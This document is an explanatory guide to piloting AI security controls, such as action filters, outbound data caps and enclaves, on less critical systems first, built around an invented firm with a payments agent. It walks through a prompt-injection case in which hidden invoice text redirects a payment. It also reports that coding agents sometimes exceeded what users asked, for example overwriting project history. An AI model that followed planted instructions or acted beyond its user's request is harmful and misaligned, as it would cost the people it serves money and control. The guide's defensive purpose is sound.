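# Piloting AI security controls on non-critical systems before wider rollout

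## What a control pilot is and why it starts with less critical systems

A control pilot is a time-limited trial of a security control on a few systems, run to decide whether to use the control more widely. Security teams worked this way long before AI. They would try a new login rule on one department, see who could no longer work, and fix the rule before extending it to the whole company. Organisations that build or run AI systems now receive similar advice, usually some form of "start with non-critical systems". That phrase covers both trialling a new control and cautiously launching a new AI product, which put different things at risk.

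### Basic terms

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or misuse. Examples include encryption and a rule that two people must sign off a change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security control* as a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and meets a defined set of requirements. For AI it helps to read this definition broadly, because an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text) can do damage by sending a payment even when no secret leaks.

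A system is critical if its compromise or outage would seriously harm the organisation or others. How heavily it is used does not determine whether it is critical.

Controls differ with the stage an AI system has reached. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, divides a system's life into four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. SecurityWeek reported that earlier guidelines from US and British agencies used nearly the same division, so it is fairly settled. The phase descriptions below follow RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*. The design example comes from RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, and the examples for later phases come from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance on AI agents that six national agencies wrote together.

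| Phase | What the organisation secures | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Algorithms, data, staff and computing power | Vet data suppliers for poisoned data, which someone has corrupted to skew the model |
| Develop | Training and evaluation | Have a red team (people or programs that attack with permission) look for loopholes in the agent |
| Deploy | The finished model and the interfaces to it | Confine the agent to an enclave from which it cannot write to the logs |
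| Operate | The running system as it meets real users and data | Require a person's approval before the agent deletes critical records |

RAND's table of controls by phase lists many kinds of control under several phases, so an organisation can also pilot a control in one phase before using it in the others.

### An invented firm and its action filter

A hypothetical firm runs three AI agents. An internal document assistant finds and edits files for staff and takes 2,000 actions a day. A customer-support agent takes 40,000, and a payments agent, which pays suppliers, takes 10,000. The payments agent is the firm's critical system because a wrong transfer sends out money the firm may never recover. The support agent takes four times as many actions, but most of its mistakes require only an apology.

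The firm worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. For example, an invoice might contain instructions, in white text on a white background, to send the money to a different account. The firm has built an action filter that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those outside the user's request. Suppose an accountant asks the payments agent to pay this month's approved invoices, and the agent reads the doctored invoice and proposes to change the supplier's bank details. The filter blocks the change because the accountant's request did not mention bank details.

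The firm is fictional, but published guidance recommends similar controls. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS, advises organisations to validate agents' requests while the agents are running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before they are carried out.

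Such a filter can also make false blocks, stopping legitimate actions. Perhaps the supplier really has changed banks, and the accountant assumed the agent would update the record. If the filter wrongly stopped one legitimate action in a hundred, it would block about 20 of the document assistant's actions a day and about 100 of the payments agent's, some of them wages or overdue bills. The firm does not know the true rate before it tries the filter on real work, and it would rather measure it on the document assistant, where a mistake means an unedited file.

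### Control pilot and limited release

Suppose all three agents are already in service and the firm pilots the filter on only the document assistant for eight weeks. In that time, the payments agent takes 560,000 actions without the filter. It keeps any older protections it had, such as spending limits. But if someone plants instructions in an invoice in week three, the filter the firm already owns will not be in place to stop the transfer.

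Suppose instead that the payments agent is a new product. The firm lets five accountants use it for small invoices only, with the filter running from the first day, and raises the limits over the following months. This is a limited release, in which an organisation offers an AI product to few users or for few tasks at first and widens the offer later. If the agent is easy to fool, the loss is small. Going slowly here also means losing the hours of work the agent would have saved, but it leaves the firm no more open to attack than before.

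A limited release keeps the stakes low while safeguards mature, whereas a control pilot leaves existing critical systems without the new control for a time. An argument for one therefore does not carry over to the other. For example, caution is a good reason to launch a payments agent slowly. But if the agent is already running, caution can support either adding a filter or waiting, because a fraudulent payment may go through without the filter and legitimate payments may be halted with it.

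The firm learns about the filter from a control pilot and mostly about the agent from a limited release. If it combines the two by launching a new agent to a few users with an untested filter, a first month without incidents is hard to interpret. The filter may have worked, the agent may have been robust without it, or nobody may have tried to attack the agent.

### The origin in zero trust

The advice to try controls on lesser systems first has a well-documented source in zero trust, an approach to security that checks every access request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's main publication on the subject, explains that under the older model, attackers who breach the perimeter can move unhindered from one machine to the next. In a zero trust design, a component called the policy engine evaluates each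 request using records of who is asking, from which device, and for what. *Planning for a Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, 2022) states that resources by default refuse all connections except those that policy explicitly allows.

That default makes the order of introduction important. If the security team forgets an old server or an obscure service account, the new system cuts it off, which is a false block. Rose and colleagues warn that incomplete knowledge will most often cause a business process to fail, because the policy engine denies requests when it lacks information. They add that few organisations get their rules complete at the first attempt, and that even administrators may lose access they need.

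Their remedy, in section 7.3.3, is that an organisation "may wish to start with a low-risk business process", since disruption there will probably not hurt the whole organisation. More critical processes can follow once it has gained enough experience. They also suggest using a pilot as a "proving ground" before users leave the old infrastructure, and running the new rules in a reporting-only mode at first. These steps describe a control pilot, in which a new control is introduced in stages to a business process that is already running.

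Rose and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk systems because of outages, not attacks, so their idea of low risk depends on how many people a failure would disrupt. For a first migration, an organisation may prefer an application with a limited set of users, such as a purchasing system, to one that everybody depends on, such as email. A thief might well see the purchasing system as the more valuable target. In the invented firm, the payments agent could seem a sensible first candidate judged only by how many staff a failure would interrupt, but it would come last if ranked by how much a successful attack would cost. Rose and colleagues treat the early steps as practice for the migration's overall goal, which is to protect the organisation's highest-value data.

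John Kindervag, who introduced the zero trust model around 2010 as an analyst at Forrester Research, also came to favour starting with less critical systems. He used to think that organisations should begin with their most sensitive data because it mattered most, but in *The Zero Trust Learning Curve*, Kindervag (2020) writes that experience had shown him this was wrong. The most sensitive systems are often fragile, and many people do not know how they work. Projects that began there frequently failed, and the organisations then blamed zero trust. Kindervag thinks they failed because nobody on the staff had ever built a zero trust environment.

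So he proposes a sequence of steps, each covering one "protect surface", his term for a small area around a single asset, application, service or piece of data.

- Learning surfaces come first. They have low sensitivity, because people need "the ability to fail without retribution". Test environments are ideal, but he would accept the web page with the cafeteria's weekly specials.
- Practice surfaces are somewhat more sensitive, though still well short of the organisation's "crown jewels".
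- High-value surfaces follow once the staff have practised and gained confidence.

After that peak, the curve comes down again as the team works through the remaining, less important systems. A few such systems go first because the staff can learn on them, and the rest wait until the important ones are safe. An organisation that took "non-critical first" to mean "all non-critical systems first" would leave its most important systems until the end, which is nearly the opposite of what Kindervag intends.

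The evidence for the curve is one practitioner's experience, described on the blog of a company that sells security products. Kindervag doesn't say how many projects failed or compare them with organisations that started with their most critical systems and succeeded. His diagnosis is plausible, and the NIST publication gives a similar order, but both mainly address whether people can install a control without breaking things. Piloting a control on a cafeteria web page reveals little about whether it stops attackers.

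In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025) again tells organisations to begin with lower-value systems, practise, and then turn to the crown jewels. He also calls attacks "imminent, not hypothetical" and says organisations should not delay protecting obvious vulnerabilities. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because if an attack on the crown jewels is imminent, practising elsewhere leaves them exposed for longer. Kindervag does not say how long the practice may last.

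### How AI guidance uses the idea

Recent guidance on AI also moves from low stakes to high stakes, but it mostly applies this order to the AI product rather than the control. In *Securing AI in 2025*, a SANS blog post, Lee writes, "Deploy AI in non-critical systems first, then expand as security controls mature." This is advice for a limited release of AI, in which critical systems go without it until the controls have improved enough. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for advice about where to try the controls.

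The line is also Lee's own. His post summarises SANS guidelines that he helped to write, but the guidelines contain no such rule. Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Draft*, version 1.1 of the guidelines, where they observe that many organisations are adopting AI slowly and choosing where to use it according to risk. The December 2025 version has no such rule either. Lee also doesn't say how an organisation would recognise a mature control, so his line gives the order of the rollout but no test for when to expand it.

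The six agencies give more detail in joint guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The other five are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the heading of progressive deployment, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation give an agent little access and autonomy at first and increase both in phases. Early on, it might confine the agent to a sandbox or a restricted set of software interfaces. It should use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to remove access after failures. The stated aim is to limit risk until operators and users understand what the agent can and cannot do. This is close to Kindervag's argument about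 learning, applied to a product rather than a control.

This too is clearly limited release, because the agencies do not stage the safeguards. They list measures that an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent, including strong authentication, the minimum access needed for each role, and credentials that expire when a job ends. They want other controls, such as deny lists and isolation, at deployment. They refer readers to NIST's zero trust publication only as a framework to align agent controls with, and that recommendation does not draw on the publication's passage about starting with a low-risk process.

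The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the invented firm's payments agent. Yet the agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, so plenty of real organisations are presumably in the firm's position. It is too late for them to start with a limited release of the agent. If such an organisation wants to try a new control on a less critical system first, its support has to come from the zero trust paper, not from Lee or the six agencies. The paper's reasons are fragile systems, inexperienced staff and the damage done by blocking legitimate work, and they fit the action filter well. Whether they justify leaving payments unfiltered for eight weeks depends on the control and on how likely an attack is in the meantime. For some controls,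 it is better to protect the critical system straight away.

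## Deciding which controls to pilot and which to apply everywhere now

A pilot leaves the critical system without the new control for a while, so the organisation should learn enough from it to justify the delay. An organisation doesn't need an eight-week pilot on a document assistant to know that a second login factor keeps out a thief who has only the password. It is harder to know whether an AI-based filter will delay wage payments, because that depends on the organisation's own work.

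These questions, asked in order, sort most controls:

1. Does the critical system lack a protection that it should have had before it went live? If so, add it there now.
2. Do security teams already understand the control well, and is it unlikely to stop legitimate work? If so, apply it everywhere, starting with the critical systems.
3. For any other control, would the pilot probably save more, by making a botched introduction less likely, than the delay would cost? If so, pilot it. If not, put it on the critical system now and keep staff ready to switch it off.
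4. If the critical system has to wait, what will protect it in the meantime, and on what date does the wait end?

For some common controls, the answers come out roughly as follows.

| Control | What could go wrong on a running system | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | A few people cannot log in for a day | Critical systems now |
| Logging | Storage fills up, or the logs expose private data | Critical systems now |
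| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | The agent loses access that it did need | Critical systems now, beginning with access it never uses |
| Patching (installing security updates) | A faulty update stops the system | Critical systems within days, after a short test |
| AI-based action filter | It blocks legitimate actions at an unknown rate | Pilot |
| Limits on outbound data | Backups and large transfers stall | Pilot |
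| Hardware-isolated computing | Processing slows, or software needs rewriting | Pilot |

### Protections that should not wait

The first question can be answered using the prerequisites for any AI agent that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set in Appendix A of their guidance. These include strong authentication, minimal access, a sandboxed infrastructure with encryption and rate limits, checks on outside suppliers' software, and an incident response plan that the organisation tests regularly. If the payments agent lacks one of these, it is already running without something the agencies consider a condition for starting. Trying the missing measure on the document assistant first would only leave the payments agent without it for longer.

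A control missing from Appendix A may still need to be applied now. The appendix names neither patching nor logging, but neither should wait. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies ask for comprehensive logs of what live agents do. In plans published in October 2024 for guarding its most valuable models, the AI company Anthropic (2026) said it intended to patch staff devices automatically, restrict the access of any device that fell behind, and store its main security logs in one place.

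The list also includes zero trust, which needs a staged introduction, so being on the list doesn't mean a measure should be switched on across the company at once.

Least privilege is harder to classify because removing access can stop legitimate work, just as a filter can. But delaying it is dangerous. The agencies describe an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The invented firm can reduce this danger without a pilot. If its logs show that the payments agent has not opened the personnel files in three months, it can remove that access now and review the rest more carefully.

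### Controls that suit a pilot

The action filter's rate of false blocks is unknown, and the filter also costs money to run. If a second AI model checks every action, the firm pays for 52,000 checks a day across its three agents, and each check may delay the action.

Limits on outbound data protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. They work because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With outbound traffic capped at 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and the security team has a good chance of noticing. However, the cap slows legitimate transfers by just as much, and few organisations know exactly what leaves their computing clusters. Anthropic's *Activating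 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes it as a benefit that introducing the limits forced the company to understand how data flowed out of its systems. A team could gain much of that understanding by piloting the limits on a cluster that holds no valuable weights.

Hardware-isolated computing processes data inside a secure enclave, a protected area that other software on the same machine cannot read. Advice on whether to pilot it conflicts. RAND lists enclaves with multifactor authentication among its baseline controls for the design phase, which suggests that they should not wait for a pilot. But that phase comes before development begins, when a team can still choose hardware and software to suit the enclave. If the firm moved a payments agent that already runs elsewhere into an enclave, it would not know in advance how much the move would slow the agent or what it would cost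 each month. RAND's advice is therefore the better guide for a new critical system, but a short pilot seems reasonable for an existing one.

### The case for starting with the most valuable systems

Attackers can target a firm's critical systems while it pilots a control on less important ones. A criminal who can plant instructions in documents will aim at the agent that can send money, so piloting a filter on the document assistant for eight weeks may prevent almost none of the firm's likely losses. Even the NIST paper makes protecting the highest-value data the goal of a migration, so it is fair to ask why this data should be among the last to benefit.

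Kindervag once favoured starting with critical systems but changed his mind after seeing projects fail. A failed start there can leave those systems unprotected for longer than a pilot elsewhere would, though this concern is weaker when the control is familiar and easy to install. Organisations can resolve much of the dispute by deciding separately for each control. The case for starting with critical systems is right for authentication and patching, and weakest for a filter that nobody has tried.

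US federal policy instead tried to protect everything at once. Yeske (2026), in *Defining Protect Surfaces in Federal Zero Trust Implementation*, argues that this has left agencies protecting nothing in particular. Yeske wrote the paper as a master's thesis at the National Defense University. He led zero trust work at the Department of the Navy and then at the Department of Homeland Security, and now works for a security vendor. He says the directives apply each task to whole agencies, with no instruction to identify the specific systems, data or services that matter. The Department of Defense, for example, set its components 91 activities to complete by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. In February 2025, about halfway through the schedule, they had completed 14%. Civilian agencies made broad progress, but Yeske finds no goal that they had fully met.

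Yeske would keep the tasks but have agencies complete them for one defined set of systems at a time. He admits that this temporarily leaves some systems less protected than others, but considers it better than the present result. He disagrees with those who want critical systems to go first, and says industry best practice is to start with systems of low sensitivity and low criticality. He reads NIST's advice the same way.

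Yeske's figures show slow progress, but they don't show that the agency-wide scope caused it. He offers no comparison with a department that went system by system, and the number of completed activities is a weak measure of how much security improved. Two of his examples of overreach, multifactor authentication and the removal of outdated password rules, are measures an organisation should apply everywhere. He acknowledges that more systems now use multifactor authentication. His criticism is stronger for controls that a team must design around each system, such as rules about who can access which data and under what conditions.

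### Anthropic's early use of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic applied new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, rather than starting with a less critical one. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, lighter ASL-2 standard.

ASL-3 has two parts. The deployment standard is meant to stop people from using a model to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its central control is a set of classifiers, AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous content. The security standard is meant to stop criminals and other attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic describes more than 100 new security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights.

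Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, only that it could no longer rule out the need. It acted anyway because it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and because it wanted to start refining them. It expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Organisations usually try a control on a less critical system first so that they can learn from it, but here the need to learn was a reason for Anthropic to start with its top model.

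Anthropic reduced the risk of doing this by limiting the control's scope, where a pilot would have started on a less important system. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so most users would never encounter them, and vetted organisations doing legitimate research could get exemptions. Before the launch, Anthropic also tested the classifiers on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and paid outside researchers to find ways round them. The researchers and other testers found a few, and Anthropic identified fixes. The limits on outbound data had fewer safeguards. Anthropic called them preliminary and experimental but applied them directly to the environment that held the weights.

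Anthropic started early but did not cover everything. In the same month, according to its change log, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's example gives other organisations limited guidance. Its account, written at launch, explains the decision but includes no count of false blocks in service, so it doesn't show that this order worked better than another would have. Its situation was also unusual. Classifiers have nothing dangerous to stop on a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon, so leaving the strongest model until last would have left the real hazard unguarded while the controls ran on weaker models. Opus 4 was also new, so customers had not yet built work on it that the classifiers could interrupt. The invented firm is partly in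 the same position, because its document assistant cannot send money, but suppliers and staff already depend on its payments agent.

In 2025, Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if the model turned out not to need stronger protections. It has since rewritten its policy but kept the ASL-3 protections. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, it plans to maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. It no longer bases its recommendations to the rest of the industry on numbered safety levels, and instead recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe. Anthropic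 (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

### What the delay costs

An organisation can estimate for itself whether a particular control should wait. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose the payments agent has a 6% chance each year of a breach that costs L, and the filter would halve that chance. The filter is then worth 3% of L a year, so a six-month delay costs 1.5% of L. Suppose also that installing the filter on the payments agent without a pilot carries a 20% chance of a failure that costs C, such as the firm being unable to pay its suppliers for a week, and that a pilot would cut that chance to 5%. The pilot then saves 15% of C.

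The pilot is worthwhile if 15% of the cost of a botched introduction is more than 1.5% of the cost of a breach, which means the botched introduction must cost more than a tenth as much as the breach. If a breach would cost $2 million, a botched introduction would have to cost more than $200,000.

In general, the pilot pays when

C ÷ L > (yearly chance of a breach × share of it the control removes × length of the delay in years) ÷ (reduction in the chance of a failed introduction).

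The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Cost of the delay | The pilot pays if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pilot, as above | 1.5% of L | 10% of L |
| Eight-week pilot that teaches as much | 0.46% of L | 3% of L |
| Eight-week pilot that cuts the chance of failure only to 10% | 0.46% of L | 4.6% of L |
| Six-month pilot, yearly chance of a breach 24% | 6% of L | 40% of L |
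| Six-month pilot, interim protection cuts the yearly chance to 2% | 0.5% of L | 3.3% of L |

The last row assumes that the firm keeps the interim protection until it trusts the filter, with or without a pilot, and that the filter halves the remaining risk. In these examples, a short pilot does better even if the firm learns less from it. A serious rise in the threat during the pilot, such as news that criminals are attacking payment agents at similar firms, can reverse the decision.

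The same calculation shows why a second login factor should not wait for a pilot. Suppose it would also halve the risk of a breach, but has only a 2% chance of a damaging failure, which a pilot would cut to 1%. A six-month pilot would be worthwhile only if the failure cost at least one and a half times as much as the breach, and a day of failed logins would cost far less than that.

C is easy to underestimate. After a bad week with the filter, the finance department may refuse to take it back for two years. At 3% of L a year, the lost protection alone comes to 6% of L, more than half of what the six-month pilot needs to be worthwhile. This loss falls on the same critical systems that attackers target, so any decision to start with those systems should take it into account.

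The inputs are the weakest part of this calculation. Few firms could say whether their yearly chance of such a breach is 2% or 20%, or whether a new filter would stop 10% or 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Over those ranges, a six-month delay costs from 0.1% to 8% of L. If the pilot reduces the chance of failure by 5 to 25 percentage points, the break-even value of C runs from 0.4% to 160% of L. Better data will not arrive soon. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still immature, vary between scenarios, and only partly capture real conditions.

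The calculation can settle lopsided cases, such as the login factor. It can't settle close ones, but it still helps by making people write down their guesses. A finance director and a security chief who disagree about the pilot may find that they differ only on the cost of a week without payments, which the firm can look into. If the answer still depends on a guess, it makes sense to shorten the pilot and protect the payments agent by other means.

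### Protecting the systems that wait

Interim protection can be simple, but it must be something the organisation already knows how to do, or it will need its own pilot. The six agencies' advice for running agents includes several options. The organisation can require a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. The organisation can also issue credentials for sensitive actions only at the moment of use, isolate a high-risk agent from other systems, and set rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

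In the invented firm, the best candidate is human approval of any change to a supplier's bank details and any first payment to a new account. If one in 200 of the payments agent's 10,000 daily actions needs approval, someone must handle 50 requests a day, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. The approver phones the supplier on a number already on file, because an attacker who altered the invoice may also have changed the phone number on it. This check would catch the false bank details that the filter is meant to catch, but not a planted instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice. After a month of harmless requests, the approver may also start approving them without checking.

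The firm could also use the agent less. Anthropic did this with a new model, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company held back full internal use and limited what staff could do with the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Similarly, the payments agent might pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed sum, while staff handle the rest. The firm would save less labour, and that loss is part of the cost of the pilot.

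These measures make it easier to keep waiting, so the firm should fix the end date before the pilot starts and name the person who must decide again if it overruns. If the firm can neither staff the approvals nor restrict the agent, it should redo the calculation with the full 6% risk, and may well find that the payments agent should get the filter first.

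## Choosing the pilot system or lifecycle phase

If the invented firm decides that it can delay adding the filter to its payments agent, it could try the filter first on either of its other two agents. For some controls, an organisation can choose a lifecycle phase instead, for example by trying the control only when it trains a model or only when it puts one into service.

### Six criteria for a pilot system

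A failure on the pilot system should do little harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The US Department of Defense (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, has system owners rate the possible impact on each separately. An outage of the firm's document assistant would have little impact, because staff can edit their own files for a day, but the impact on confidentiality may be high if the assistant can open personnel files. The Department recommends reviewing the rating at least whenever a system comes up for re-authorisation, since AI systems can start to produce new types of data.

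The pilot system also needs real separation from the critical ones, which an organisation chart won't show. Rose and colleagues advise planners to list everything a candidate process uses or affects, including login systems, databases, logging and service accounts. The firm's list might show that the document assistant saves incoming invoices to the folder the payments agent reads from. A control that wrongly blocked the assistant would then delay payments, and an attacker could use the assistant to reach the payments agent. The team can test the list by switching the assistant off for an hour and seeing what else stops. It can also try the assistant's credentials on the payment system, which should reject them.

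The pilot system's similarity to the critical system matters most in what the control acts on. For an action filter, that means the kinds of action, the people who write the content the agent reads, and the way users word their requests. The team can sort a few hundred recent actions from each agent by type, then count how many of the payments agent's action types the candidate also performs. The underlying infrastructure also matters because, as DoD points out, a model can inherit protections from it. If the assistant runs on a hosted platform that already screens incoming files, and the payments agent doesn't, a good pilot result may be due more to the platform than to the filter.

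The pilot system must perform enough actions for the team to learn from, counting only those the control would judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working action filter for the company's coding agent. To save time and money, the filter's AI classifier skips file reads and ordinary edits inside the user's project. If similar exemptions covered 90% of the document assistant's work at the invented firm, the filter would judge 200 actions a day instead of 2,000. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the team would see about 45 false blocks in eight weeks, and perhaps none would involve a supplier's record.

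The system's owner has to be willing to host the pilot, and general support is weak evidence of that. The team can ask the owner to name someone who will review blocked actions every day, and to agree in advance on how many false blocks the department will tolerate. An owner who won't do either will probably demand an end to the pilot the first week it causes problems.

Finally, rollback should be easy, and the team should rehearse it before the pilot starts. Switching off a filter may take a minute, but someone still has to find and complete the actions it blocked. Controls that change stored data are harder to reverse. If a pilot re-encrypts the assistant's files, for instance, going back means decrypting them all, so the rehearsal should use a realistic volume of files.

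### The conflict between safety and likeness

The features that make a system safe to experiment on often make it unlike the critical system. The document assistant is safer than the payments agent because colleagues write most of what it reads and it can't pay anyone. For the same reasons, a pilot on the assistant will seldom test a filter against hostile content or actions with serious consequences.

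The firm could make the pilot more realistic by copying last month's invoices into the assistant's folders, but a leak would then do more harm because the invoices contain suppliers' bank details. Fake invoices would be safe, but they would probably lack the odd formats and half-finished correspondence that might confuse a filter.

Settings also carry over poorly from one system to another. By default, Anthropic's filter trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and users add the storage, websites and internal services they consider their own. The hypothetical firm would likewise need a list of trusted folders for the document assistant and a list of trusted suppliers and accounts for the payments agent. Staff who spent weeks correcting the first list would learn how to maintain such a list, but not which suppliers belong on the second.

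A scoring table can make the trade-off explicit. These scores are invented and run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Likeness is how closely a system resembles the payments agent, which appears in the last column for comparison.

| Criterion | Document assistant | Support agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of failure | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Separation from critical systems | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Likeness to the payments agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
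| Enough activity | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Willing owner | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Easy rollback | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The support agent scores 4 for likeness because it reads messages from outsiders and changes customers' records in response. Its owner is less keen because customers would notice every false block.

The choice depends on the weights.

| Weights | Document assistant | Support agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
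| All six equal | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Safety first: cost of failure 30%, separation 20%, rollback 20%, the rest 10% each | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Learning first: likeness 40%, activity 20%, the rest 10% each | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The two candidates tie when all criteria have equal weight. The support agent wins if the firm gives likeness more than a sixth of the total weight and splits the rest equally among the other criteria. Changing one candidate's score by a single point on any criterion would also break the tie, so a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is the better pilot.

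With the learning-first weights, the payments agent scores higher than the document assistant, even though the purpose of the pilot is to keep an untested filter away from payments. In a weighted average, a high score for likeness can offset an unacceptable risk. The firm should therefore set minimums first, for example by ruling out any system that scores 1 for cost of failure or separation, and apply the weights only to the remaining systems.

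The weights should reflect what the firm most needs to find out. If nobody on its staff has ever run an action filter, the document assistant is the better pilot, because they first need to learn how to install, adjust and switch off the filter. If they already have that experience, they will learn more from the support agent, because the main unknown is how the filter treats requests from outsiders. Under Kindervag's learning curve, the firm would pilot the filter on both in turn. With the earlier figures, a second eight-week pilot would raise the cost of the delay from 0.46% to 0.92% of the cost of a breach. That modest increase is worthwhile if the support agent reveals problems the assistant could not, but wasted if the first pilot has already shown that the filter doesn't work.

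### Piloting in a single phase

Some controls apply to building and releasing a model, so for these the choice of phase matters more than the choice of running system. The security guide by Hodgson and colleagues is useful for choosing a phase, though the boundaries between its four phases are partly a convention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses six stages in its data security guidance, and DoD notes that the lifecycle is not necessarily linear, because a live system may receive new training data or a new model. A check in the design phase has to run again each time that happens.

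RAND's table sorts controls into 15 families, such as access control, logging, and the integrity of models and other files. Eleven appear in all four phases, and none appears in only one, so a pilot confined to one phase will nearly always test only part of a family. RAND repeats controls across phases deliberately, because the same safeguard works differently in each phase and a gap in any of them "can undermine the entire system".

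Within each phase, RAND ranks controls by how much they could reduce risk. It takes lists of threats from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and matches each control to the threats it would reduce. It then scores each control by a weighted sum of those threats. RAND calls the ranking a starting point, since an organisation's own threats and existing protections may differ.

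That warning matters in the deploy phase. The six controls that RAND ranks highest there all address theft, by restricting access to model weights, encrypting them or storing them safely. Checking the weights against a digital signature appears only in RAND's full list, as a control against tampering and supply chain attacks but not theft. This ranking suits a company that has spent heavily on training a secret model. A firm that downloads a free public model faces little risk from theft and much more from a tampered copy, so it should rank signature checks higher.

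Action filtering isn't on RAND's short list for the operate phase either, where RAND favours monitoring and input validation. The closest entries in RAND's full list are enforcing limits on a model's role and restricting the services it can reach. A high rank also doesn't mean that a control needs a pilot, since access limits rank high in several phases.

The hypothetical firm could run a pilot in any of the four phases if it fine-tunes a public model for the document assistant, that is, trains the model further on the firm's own documents.

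#### Design: checking where data comes from

RAND's baseline controls for this phase include checks that an organisation collects only valid and authorised data. For a pilot, the firm could require a record for each of the 3,000 documents it plans to use for fine-tuning. The record would list the document's source, permitted uses and hash (a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file). The firm would set aside any document without a complete record.

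The pilot would show how many documents fail and how long the records take to repair. Many may fail. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found missing or ambiguous records across widely used datasets. AI models can help fill the gaps, but they may invent a plausible origin.

The pilot would miss poisoned documents whose records are in order. It also wouldn't prove that the firm trained its model only on the approved documents. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods lack an efficient way to cryptographically tie training data records to the resulting model.

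#### Develop: a hardened training environment

Software used only during development can do as much harm as software in the finished product. OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that a malicious component there could gain access to the training data or the model's parameters. RAND recommends isolating training environments, limiting who can enter them, and watching the training process for signs of poisoning. (It lists the hardening of training systems under design, another sign of how loosely these phases divide.)

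The firm could run the same fine-tuning job twice, once in its usual environment and once in an isolated one with approved software packages and no internet access. Comparing the runs would show which tools stop working and how much time the restrictions add. A red team could then try to get a malicious package into the isolated environment.

But isolation does not clean the data that the firm brings in. OWASP suggests that the engineers who process data work in a separate environment from those who train the model, so that the training environment can run its own checks on incoming data. A pilot of the training environment alone would not cover the data engineers' environment or protect the model after it leaves training.

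#### Operate: action filtering

This is the pilot the firm already has in mind, and Anthropic's figures give some idea of what it might find. The filter blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones taken by Anthropic employees' coding agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes but hadn't said that it could overwrite the project's history.

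The hypothetical accountant's request to pay approved invoices is similarly unclear about bank details. A pilot on the document assistant would show how often the filter misjudges vague requests about files. The firm would learn less about vague requests involving money, and nothing about whether someone had tampered with the assistant's model before it went into service.

The pilot should also compare the filter with whatever it would replace. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a concern for a firm that plans to have one person approve 50 payment changes a day, although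 the testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to care. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

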